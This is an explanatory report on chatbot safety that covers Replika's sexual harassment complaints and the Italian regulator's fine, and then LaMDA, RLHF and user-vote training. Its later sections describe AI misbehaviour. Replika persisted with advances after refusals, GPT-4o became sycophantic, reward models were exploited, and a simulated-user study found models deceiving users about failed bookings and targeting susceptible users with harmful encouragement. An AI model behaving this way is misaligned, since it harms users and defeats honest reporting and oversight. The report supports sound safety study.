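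Before the release, Scatter Lab checked a random sample of replies and found 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. Lee reports this figure in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* but doesn't give the sample size, define "safe" or say who judged the replies. If the figure is right, 0.44% of replies were unsafe, or about one in 227. A user who received 300 replies in a day would get 1.3 unsafe ones on average, and Scatter Lab counted how many users had more than 300 exchanges on their first day.

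The figure at least measures the remaining harm, which Luka did not do. Scatter Lab replaced the training data, the method of producing replies and the safeguards together, so the figure does not show how much each change contributed. The company also did not publish a matching figure for the first Luda. Random sampling fairly represents ordinary use, but if few of the sampled users were trying to provoke the bot, the average is a poor guide to how it behaved when someone did.

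### The developers' case

Luka's safeguards do different jobs. Cleaner data makes harmful drafts rarer, and curated answers give the model something to say to a hostile user. Live labels can take the current conversation into account. Prepared scripts cover subjects where a wrong reply could be dangerous, and Luka also used them as a stopgap when a controversy broke out, because retraining takes time. Users can report messages they found unwelcome. Dropping any of these safeguards because it is imperfect would probably let more harm through. In tests by Xu and colleagues, even a topic classifier that worked badly alone caught about 40% of the harmful replies that the content classifiers missed.

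The argument for learning from live use is also strong. Suppose one user in 10,000 would think of a particular way to provoke a bot. A pilot with 2,000 people has an 18% chance of including such a user, while 820,000 people would include about 82. No affordable pilot would find most of these rare attacks. Scatter Lab planned to train on hostile messages, as Meta later did with some success when it retrained BlenderBot 3's classifier.

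Replika's layers probably overlap more than their number suggests. Luka used the same five labels to filter candidate replies in training and to guide live conversations. If one classifier did both jobs, it probably made the same mistakes in both. User votes come from a different source, but like many classifiers, they tend to let through replies that cheerfully agree with something hateful. Luka published no data showing how often one layer caught what another had missed.

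Learning from live use also exposes some users to harmful replies before they are corrected, so the speed of the company's response matters a great deal. Oh dates the first widely noticed forum post about sexualising Luda to 30 December 2020. Scatter Lab defended the bot nine days later and suspended it only after complaints about hate speech were followed by complaints about privacy.

The problem can also return in a company's next product. Scatter Lab later launched Zeta, a platform where users aged 14 and over chat with fictional characters. Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found profanity and vulgar language rampant there.

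## 2017 to 2025: Replika users report sexual messages that refusals and downvotes did not stop

Luka's account of its safeguards gives no error rate, so users' complaints are the fullest public evidence of how well the safeguards worked. According to PC Gamer, the news site Vice reported in January 2023 that Replika was making unwanted sexual advances, including asking users to undress. The summary in the OECD's *Replika AI Companion App Accused of Unsolicited Sexual Advances and Harassment* (2023) mentions minors and survivors of sexual assault among those affected.

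Namvarpour and two colleagues at Drexel University then searched six years of app reviews and found 800 complaints of sexual harassment by Replika, some from 2017, the year it was released. They posted the study as a preprint in April 2025 and published it that October.

### Finding 800 complaints in 154,315 reviews

The researchers narrowed down the reviews in five steps.

1. They collected 154,315 English reviews from the US version of the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023.
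2. They dropped 51,730 reviews that had fewer than six tokens or more than 68.
3. An automatic sentiment classifier picked out the negative reviews, which left 35,105.
4. GPT-3.5 marked 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment by Replika.
5. People read the 1,040 and rejected 240 as false alarms.

The study defined harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. The instructions to GPT-3.5 gave unsolicited flirting as an example of harassment, so the 800 complaints range from mild flirtation to descriptions of sexual violence.

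GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 reviews, and 800 of those flags were correct, a precision of 77%. Its recall is unknown because nobody read the other 34,065 negative reviews. If 1% of those contained a complaint it missed, the true total would be about 1,140. The researchers compared its labels with those of two people on 500 reviews and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Recall can't be calculated from this kappa, because kappa combines misses and false alarms. GPT-4 did slightly better, with a kappa of 0.84, but cost too much to run on all the reviews.

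Two researchers then practised labelling the complaints on three samples, each a tenth of the total, until they agreed well enough. One of them labelled the rest. A review could receive more than one label.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent advances, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1 |
| Unwanted photos, sent or requested | 106 | 13.2 |
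| Sexual teasers for paid features | 93 | 11.6 |
| Votes, stop commands or relationship settings that failed | 85 | 10.6 |
| Advances very early in the relationship | 79 | 9.9 |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9 |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6 |

In 21 of the reviews (2.6%), the writers also identified themselves as minors.

These percentages are shares of complaints, although Drexel University's press release, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, wrongly gives the first as "22% of users". The categories also overlap. A bot that carried on after a user typed "stop" could belong in the first row or the fourth, and some of the 177 reviewers in the first row had also tried refusals and downvotes, so the number who described a failed control is probably higher than 85.

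### What happened after a downvote, a refusal or a change of settings

Namvarpour and colleagues cite one reviewer who complained that Replika kept trying to start a relationship however often the reviewer downvoted it. The team reworded the reviews it printed so that nobody could trace the writers. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of Replika conversations, includes a case in which a user downvoted the bot during a role-play and it replied with a string of insults.

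Luka's description of its system helps explain why downvotes could fail. In May 2023, the company told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it collected users' reactions, such as "dislike" or "offensive", with snippets of the surrounding conversation. It said it removed names and other identifying details, shuffled the snippets and used them to improve the model that all users shared. The Garante summarised this account in its decision against Luka, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

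A vote handled this way can't adjust one person's Replika to what that person dislikes. It can only slightly change the model that all users share, and votes from users who enjoy flirtation can offset it. Someone who downvoted 50 advances in an evening would have had no reason to expect fewer the next day, although the app gave users the impression that downvoting would help. Luka may have used votes in other ways that it did not describe to the Garante.

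Refusals failed in at least two ways. Some reviewers said the bot carried on immediately after they said "no" or "stop". One told the bot they were in a relationship, and it replied that it would tie them up and have its way with them. In other cases the bot seemed not to retain what users had told it. One reviewer said they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but received sexual messages on the second day.

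Luka told the Garante that the model based its replies on the latest messages in a conversation, so by the second day its input may no longer have included the user's refusal. That can't explain an advance straight after "no", when the refusal was among the latest messages. Either the model had not learned to stop or something else in the app produced that advance.

Relationship settings did not always prevent unwanted advances, though they should have been the most reliable control because users choose them in advance and the program can store them permanently. One reviewer who wanted a friend received "romantic selfies" while upset about their boyfriend. Another chose the "brother" setting specifically to prevent advances, but the bot still made them. Users had to pay for some of these settings, including sibling and mentor.

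Even some users who chose a romantic partner complained. One had paid $5 for that setting and reported that the bot "assaults using asterisk roleplay", meaning it described violent actions between asterisks. In this case, the bot may have applied the setting as designed.

The failures were most serious for children. One reviewer, who said they were in elementary school, reported that the bot flirted with them and called the two of them a couple. Another said the bot kept making role-play sexual after they had mentioned being a minor.

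In *Uncovering Contradictions in Human-AI Interactions*, an earlier paper on the same kind of reviews, Razi and Namvarpour (2024) criticised the idea that users should train the bot. They used activity theory, which treats a tool, its users, their goals, the rules and the division of work as one system, to look for conflicts between these parts. They found a conflict over who does the work of making Replika safe, and judged the safety measures inadequate and the demands on users unrealistic.

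### Why the reviews give no error rate

Namvarpour and colleagues had no chat logs or count of conversations, so they couldn't calculate a residual rate for Replika. The 800 complaints make up 0.5% of the reviews they collected, but one review may describe a single message or two years of them, and many users never write a review.

The study makes the problem look smaller than it was. It excluded very short reviews, such as "too sexual", and long ones, which were the most likely to explain what a user had tried and how the bot responded. Its sentiment filter could also have removed friendly reviews that mentioned unwanted flirting in passing. And many users never complain, as the low rate of flags on BlenderBot 3 showed.

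The reviews could also overstate the problem. People with a grievance are more likely to write a review, and the researchers kept only negative ones. Without logs, nobody can check whether an advance that a reviewer called unprompted came after flirtation or role-play. Several reviewers wrongly believed that Luka's staff were typing the messages or watching users through their phone cameras, because the bot had told them so.

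Still, votes, refusals and settings probably all failed for some users. At least 85 reviewers described failed controls, and complaints about sexual messages also appeared elsewhere. A press article in the AI Incident Database mentions "dozens of one-star ratings" in Apple's App Store from people who wanted to turn such messages off.

The complaints do not show how often the controls failed, because users whose Replika stopped flirting after one downvote had nothing to complain about. The 85 failures would be a rate of 8.5% if 1,000 people had tried the controls, but less than 0.01% if a million had. Luka could have calculated the rate from its own records by finding users who had typed "stop" or chosen a non-romantic setting and checking what the bot sent them next.

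### Erotic selfies and the peak in complaints

The dates of the complaints are some evidence of their cause. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has said that people wrote most of Replika's early replies. In March 2020 Luka began generating replies with GPT-2, and in June it gained early access to the larger GPT-3. It stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021, and by that August it was running its own version of GPT-2, further trained on user feedback.

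Harassment complaints became more common as generated text replaced scripts. Namvarpour and colleagues think that the change of models contributed and that the in-house model may have been less constrained than its predecessors. Their only evidence is the timing. Replika also gained many users during the pandemic, and a change in the mix of users, though not growth alone, might have raised the share of reviews that mention harassment.

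The clearest rise in harassment complaints came after Luka let Replika's characters send selfies, including erotic ones from female characters, around September 2022. Male characters could send erotic selfies from December 2022, and that month the share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97%. The preprint's text dates the peak to December 2023, but the year is evidently a slip. The data end two months before that date, the preprint's timeline puts the highest share in December 2022, and the text places the peak just before the press reports of early 2023.

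Many reviewers said the bot sent a blurred picture that was recognisably a nude or an underwear photo, and the app then offered a paid subscription to reveal it. One reviewer received such an offer at the seventh message, when the bot said it had "missed" them. Vice, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, also reported complaints that the bot's selfies never showed the face or other features of the user's own character.

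Luka also promoted sexual content in its adverts for the app. Late in 2022, PC Gamer's writer saw adverts on social media that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". A company representative later said that one advert focused on romance had run for less than two weeks, had been badly executed and would not run again. PC Gamer thought this understated the number and reach of the adverts. Namvarpour and colleagues found adverts running in the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Facebook's public advert archive listed "Replika" as having paid for them.

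### The removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, users noticed that Replika, which had eagerly joined in when they said something sexually explicit, now abruptly changed the subject. Luka had not announced the change. Namvarpour and colleagues describe it as a response to an order from the Garante on 2 February. Kuyda gave Vice a different but compatible explanation on 17 February, saying that the main reason was safety and that with unfiltered models "it's just hard to make that experience safe for everyone."

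The share of reviews that complained of harassment then fell sharply. This is the study's best evidence that Luka could reduce the problem when it chose to, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because protest reviews may account for some of it. PC Gamer reported a huge spike of one-star reviews on Google Play from people angry that the sexual content had gone. If, for example, 30 of 1,000 reviews complained of harassment one month, and the next month brought 2,000 extra protest reviews but the same number of harassment complaints, the share would fall from 3% to 1%.

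The protests also showed how a blunt filter can harm users who want nearly all of the messages it blocks. Users wrote that they had lost a loving partner and called the new version "lobotomized". Some said its conversation had become worse on other subjects too, and others looked for spellings and phrases that would get past the filter. A moderator of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

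Kuyda said that Replika had always been meant for companionship and that this had "never changed". PC Gamer found this plausible because Replika grew out of a chatbot Kuyda had built from the messages of a friend who had died. At first Luka insisted that it would not reverse the filters. By 31 March, however, it was telling the Garante that only people who had been active users on 1 February could have sexual conversations, so existing users had evidently got at least some of the feature back.

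This rule determined who could receive sexual messages, and it was probably better than a ban at separating people who wanted them from people who didn't. But it relied on the date someone had used the app, so a person who had complained about sexual messages in January would also have counted as an existing user.

### The Italian regulator's order and fine

The Garante enforces data protection law, so its case against Luka was more about personal data and children than the quality of the filters. On 2 February 2023, it temporarily barred Luka from processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. The Garante said Replika posed concrete risks to minors, partly because of the replies it gave them.

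In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the ban if Luka met several conditions. Luka had to ask for users' ages at registration and prevent rejected users from entering another date of birth. It also had to submit plans for keeping out minors and for letting users report inappropriate replies so that the bot would not repeat them. Luka promised to offer Italians a free version and a paid romantic version, neither with sexual content. It argued that paying by card would be an additional age check.

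In its final decision of April 2025, the Garante found that on 2 February 2023 Replika asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and had no mechanism to block people who said they were underage. This conflicts with Luka's statement that its mobile app had kept out users under 18 even before the order. The checks Luka described in its safety post, such as asking again for a date of birth, therefore seem to have been new when it described them.

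The regulator's staff also tested the newer checks and found gaps:

- A child could register with a false date of birth, later change it to the real one in the profile, and keep access.
- After a rejection, Replika was supposed to refuse a new attempt for 24 hours, but a user could get round this with a private browser window and another email address.
- The app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and ignored less direct signs.

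The Garante welcomed Replika's button for reporting inappropriate conversations but could not determine what happened after someone used it. Two years after the complaints became public, the regulator still could not establish whether these reports had any effect, even though it had legal powers to demand information.

The Garante's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI: The Italian Data Protection Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”*, announced a €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka had not answered the formal notice of the charges or asked for a hearing, but it appealed against the decision. No ruling on the appeal had become public by early December 2026. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the same regulator's €15 million fine against OpenAI, mostly on a point of procedure, according to PPC Land (2026), so the Replika fine may not be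 final.

### Missed messages, permissive rules or a sales technique

The unwanted messages could have reached users because Replika's classifier missed them, because Luka's rules allowed them, or because Luka encouraged such messages as a way to sell subscriptions.

The classifier very probably missed some sexual messages. In the 2020 tests by Xu and colleagues, a topic classifier recognised only about a third of the messages in its sexual category. Some of the replies look like failures that no company would have wanted. For example, reviewers who asked whether the bot was a child predator said that it answered yes. When Luka described its filters to the Garante, it gave self-harm, insults and murder as examples of harmful behaviour, but not sexual advances.

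Replika could evidently recognise much sexual language. In February 2023 it suddenly began to deflect explicit remarks. Reviews also suggest that the app used keywords to detect subjects reserved for paying customers. One user complained that they could not even mention a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual" without paying. If these reports are right, the app was detecting sexual content in order to charge for it, while still sending sexual messages to other users who had asked it to stop.

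Luka's rules allowed erotic messages until February 2023, which explains more of the complaints. This fits the many reviewers who had chosen no particular setting and disliked what they received. It is a weaker explanation for complaints from users who had set Replika to be a friend or a brother, because any sensible rule would have forbidden advances to them. In those cases, either the program didn't enforce the setting or the model didn't follow it.

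The sales explanation is strongest for the photos and teasers, because a blurred picture followed by an offer to subscribe is a deliberately designed feature, not an accidental output of a language model. Based on the researchers' label counts, between 119 and 199 of the 800 complaints (15% to 25%) involved photos, teasers or both. Luka told the Garante that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, out of the reach of minors. A paywall may keep explicit pictures from users who don't pay, but those users still receive the sexual advances that advertise the pictures.

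Some of the evidence points the other way. Complaints began in 2017, years before the selfies, so the selfies can't have caused them all. A customer who had already paid for a "brother" was also a poor target for a sales pitch. And by removing erotic role-play in February 2023, Luka angered some of its most devoted users, which a company interested only in sexual revenue would hardly have done without outside pressure. (It was under such pressure from the Garante and the press.)

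Afsaneh Razi, who led the research, favours a fourth explanation that overlaps with the others. "This behavior isn't an anomaly or a malfunction," Razi said in Drexel's press release, arguing that companies were probably training on users' own conversations without screening out harmful ones. Luka trained on user feedback, and users who enjoyed sexual replies could have made them more common for everyone by upvoting them. But Luka said it filtered its data, and the researchers, who had no access to the training process, couldn't tell from the reviews how much screening took place.

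On balance, product decisions best explain the photos, the teasers and the peak of late 2022. Permissive rules and poorly enforced settings probably account for much of the rest, with classifier errors adding to both. Luka could test this by checking which labels the classifier gave to messages that users had marked as offensive. If most were labeled "romantic", the classifier had worked and the rules were at fault.

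Namvarpour and colleagues hold Luka responsible whichever explanation is right. They recommend designing companion apps around affirmative consent, meaning that a user agrees to sexual content specifically and freely and can withdraw at any time. One proposal is a safeword that always works. This would be fairly easy to build if the program, not the language model, checked for the word and switched off sexual content until the user switched it back on. The refusal would then still apply even when the model no longer took it into account. The program would still need a classifier to recognise what to block, and the classifier could miss sexual advances that are innocently worded.

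Replika's website told users that they could teach the bot to behave. Mohammad Namvarpour rejected this in Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims* (June 2025). He said people often turn to these chatbots for emotional safety, not "to take on the burden of moderating unsafe behavior", which he called "the developer's job". Replika did not respond to Live Science's request for comment. It had also not immediately responded to Reuters about the Italian fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

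## 2022 to 2026: paid ratings and user votes become training rewards

While Replika's users were downvoting unwanted advances, developers of general-purpose chatbots were starting to use human judgements more directly. In the two-stage systems of 2020, developers used crowd workers' labels to train a separate classifier, which screened finished replies. From 2022 they increasingly used such judgements to train the chatbot itself, at first from paid raters and later also from ordinary users' votes.

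### LaMDA's built-in safety score

Google's LaMDA combined the two approaches by using a single network to write replies and score them for safety. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, started from written rules that prohibited hateful remarks, stereotypes, gratuitous profanity, dangerous advice and misinformation, as well as sexually explicit or suggestive content outside contexts such as education. Even a politely worded sexual advance could therefore break the rules.

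People held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, each with five to ten exchanges. Some talked naturally about any subject they liked. Others raised a sensitive subject or tried to provoke a reply that broke the rules. Three crowd workers then checked each of LaMDA's roughly 48,000 replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of the three found no violation. This meant that a reply still counted as safe if all three thought it unsafe but each for a different reason.

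Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to predict these verdicts. To answer a user, the system then worked in four steps:

1. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies.
2. It estimated how likely raters were to call each one safe.
3. The system dropped every candidate that scored below a threshold.
4. It ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to seem, and sent the best one.

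LaMDA removed candidate replies that failed the safety check before ranking the rest by quality, so a witty reply that failed could not be chosen. The researchers also used the safety and quality scores to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million from the original training data, then trained LaMDA further on them.

They tested the result on 1,458 turns from provocative conversations that they had kept out of the training data.

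| Model size (parameters) | Safe replies before this training (%) | Safe replies after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| 8 billion | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| 137 billion | 88.0 | 95.2 |

(The finished models had also learned to look up facts. Without that step the largest model scored 94.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.)

In the largest model, unsafe replies fell from about 175 to about 70. The smallest model with training on the ratings was safer than the largest one without it, so size mattered much less than the ratings did. Crowd workers who had to write safe replies themselves still did better than LaMDA.

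Thoppilan and colleagues combined all the rules into one score, so the results don't show whether sexual or insulting replies decreased as much as, say, replies giving medical advice. They also noted that most of their testers found common faults but not rare ones.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

LaMDA still depended partly on throwing away bad drafts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes which drafts a chatbot tends to write by training it against a reward model.

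The reward model gives every reply a score, r, and the scores have to predict which of two replies workers will choose. The standard formula for the probability that a worker prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The model predicts that workers will choose A 88% of the time if A scores two points more than B, and 50% of the time if the scores are equal. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the worker's actual choice, as *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) sets out. This penalty has the same mathematical form as the Cringe loss used for BlenderBot 3x, but it compares whole replies instead of single words.

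The chatbot then writes replies to many prompts, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Workers can compare replies from the improved chatbot, and the cycle starts again. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot's word probabilities move away from their starting values. Without this penalty, the chatbot can end up giving the same high-scoring reply to everything.

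A chatbot can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes even when training penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested for this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half, then trained a chatbot with one reward model and checked its replies with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave the replies higher scores than the second did, so some of the apparent improvement came from errors specific to the first model.

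### What the 2022 assistants achieved

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked. The first round produced 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

Workers found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from an assistant trained only to be helpful than from one trained on both sets, which remained very helpful. But the two goals conflict. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other, presumably because a refusal is often the safest reply and the least useful one.

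Always continuing from the worse reply helped find faults, but it left few examples in the data of difficult conversations handled well. Bai and colleagues advised others to let workers continue from the better reply instead.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind asked workers more specific questions in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Their assistant, Sparrow, had 23 rules, such as not making threats. Each worker received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict broken rules and others to predict which replies people preferred.

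Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations (excluding those in which the worker was unsure), less often than versions without reinforcement learning. But the training did not help with the rules against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, which covered much of what users would find abusive. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. They had collected less data for these rules to spare the workers' feelings, and Sparrow could find stereotyped opinions on web forums to support its answers. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule.

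Training only on people's preferences made the replies more popular but also made them break rules more often. Later, training on general good and bad labels improved BlenderBot 3's replies without making them safer. To reduce insults, developers apparently have to ask raters about insults specifically.

### Language models as raters

Paying people to compare replies is expensive, and harmful replies are unpleasant to read, so developers began giving some of the work to language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a developer gives a model a prompt, two replies and the same instructions a human rater would get, and asks which reply is better.

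Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early example of training on labels generated by a model. People still compared replies for helpfulness, but a model chose the less harmful reply using a written list of principles. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes growing interest in model-generated labels as an alternative to human ones.

The quality of a model's safety labels depends on the conversations it labels. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which training on a model's preferences worked about as well as training on people's, including for harmless dialogue. Safety labels matter most for deliberate attacks that differ from developers' usual test material, but the paper also cites a 2026 finding that models judging harmfulness can do little better than chance on such attacks.

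The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes human feedback as still the main basis for training general-purpose models to be helpful and harmless. Models now do part of the rating, and in systems built like Anthropic's they have taken over a larger share of the harmlessness labels than of the helpfulness labels.

### What a majority label discards

All these methods need raters to agree on what is harmful, and they often disagree. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of their workers' comparisons themselves, they made the same choice as the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A few workers also had a lot of influence, because about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data by the time the team decided which workers to keep on.

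Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied disagreement about safety. They had 123 Americans rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 opinions on each conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The company's safety experts disagreed with the panel's majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that the experts rated unsafe and the majority rated safe. Aroyo and colleagues had chosen a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe conversations, so experts and crowds would probably disagree less about everyday chat. The questions also covered misinformation, political opinions and product endorsements, so some of the disagreement may reflect company policy on these topics rather than abuse that the crowd missed.

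A majority label doesn't show how many people objected. Suppose one person in three would find a certain reply unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will label it unsafe 26% of the time, so the label depends largely on which raters are chosen. A panel of 101 will almost always label it safe. The larger panel is more consistent, but a chatbot trained on its label gets no information about the third of users who would still object.

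Objections to replies can also differ between groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. On average, raters gave the same reply different ratings in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on a five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

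Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating for each reply. Part of the advantage may have come from having more data, because there were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 replies.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, caution that some disagreement is noise, which clearer instructions and better methods can reduce. The 19 careless raters in DICES support this point. But according to Ali and colleagues, Kraus and Kroll also think developers should preserve disagreement on questions of personal values. Whether a flirtatious message is offensive is often such a question.

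When a language model replaces the panel, someone must still decide whose views its ratings should represent. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared a small model's safety ratings of images, not chat, with those of a diverse group of people. The rank correlation was almost zero, at 0.024. When the researchers told the model which demographic group to represent, the correlation rose to 0.23.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

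Users know whether they wanted a message, so their votes are attractive as a training reward. OpenAI tried them in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of an update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the rewards OpenAI already used. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The new model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

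OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the votes from the other changes. The votes probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

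Several checks had failed to stop the release. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The company had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users.

The trial with users was also a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same signal it had added to the training. If users tended to upvote agreement, that would have distorted both the training and the trial.

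### Training on Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment at Meta. Users of Meta's assistant could add a heart, called a Love reaction, to any reply. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from paid raters. The reward for predicted hearts had a weight of zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

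In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

The safety score fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and for safety tended to conflict. One cause was that users seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones, so the reward model learned to score refusals lower. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped. The researchers still described the chatbots as maintaining safety, which suggests that they considered the fall small. They measured safety with an automatic score and didn't report how many harmful replies users received.

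The chatbot also learned to seek heart reactions with closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is irritating but harmless in ordinary use, and more harmful in a companion app, where a user may have asked only for friendship. Han and colleagues noticed that hearts were especially common in conversations where people were bonding with the AI.

### Susceptible users in a simulation

An average over all users can hide harm to a few of them, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Language models played the users it talked to and produced their ratings. The researchers marked especially good and bad conversations, trained the model on them with a method that needs no paired comparisons,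 and repeated the cycle.

They built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn approval.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
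| Deciding whether to try something risky | Enjoying it in the short term | Leave out the dangers |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the model could exploit every user's ratings in this way. For the personal problems, Williams and colleagues then changed most of the users so that they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and messages. It gave those users harmful encouragement and the others good advice.

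Ordinary tests would miss this. If a model behaves badly with all of the susceptible 2% of users and no one else, its overall rate of harmful replies is 2%, but a test without such users would find no harmful replies. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which the filter was less likely to detect.

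The experiment shows that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the settings to reward harm and described susceptible users in ways that implied they were gullible, although the effect didn't depend on that cue. No real people took part. The harm was bad advice and deception rather than sexual or abusive language. A companion bot trained on votes might similarly learn to make advances to people who resemble those who reward them, and would sometimes misjudge who wants them, but the experiment didn't test this.

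### Votes as an alarm and votes as a target

The main argument for using votes is that paid raters miss things. They did not take part in the conversations they rate, and they may differ from the people who use the product. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged this about LaMDA's raters, whose largest age group was 25 to 34. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) argues that feedback from users is cheaper, comes with its context and may be more representative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed with written complaints that users can also point out faults a model does not find by itself.

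This argument is weakest on representativeness, because so few people vote. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found votes on only 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations in a chat tool for programmers. The few who choose to vote may represent the views of all users no better than a paid panel does.

Critics of user votes object that people reward what pleases them. Luka had noticed this in Replika's upvotes. A sexual reply or agreement with a hateful remark can please a user, but the studies of GPT-4o and Meta's assistant did not count such replies, so the evidence that votes make them more common is indirect. Paid ratings can have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls positive human feedback in general a flawed proxy for good behaviour and links it to sycophancy. But a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, as Williams and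 colleagues point out, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's.

Much of this dispute depends on what the developer does with the votes. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot with a correlation of 0.95, but nobody had trained those versions to collect Love reactions. Once the researchers did so, the chatbot began seeking them. Votes are similarly safer for detecting problems than as a training target. A developer who sees a cluster of thumbs down can read the conversations and find out what went wrong, without teaching the chatbot to please whoever votes.

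A developer who does want to train on votes can limit the damage by requiring a minimum safety score instead of treating safety as one reward among several. In a weighted sum, enough approval can offset a lower safety score. LaMDA discarded any candidate reply that fell below its safety threshold, however appealing the reply was. Such a threshold depends on the quality of the safety score, which in LaMDA's case came from the majority judgments of three raters.

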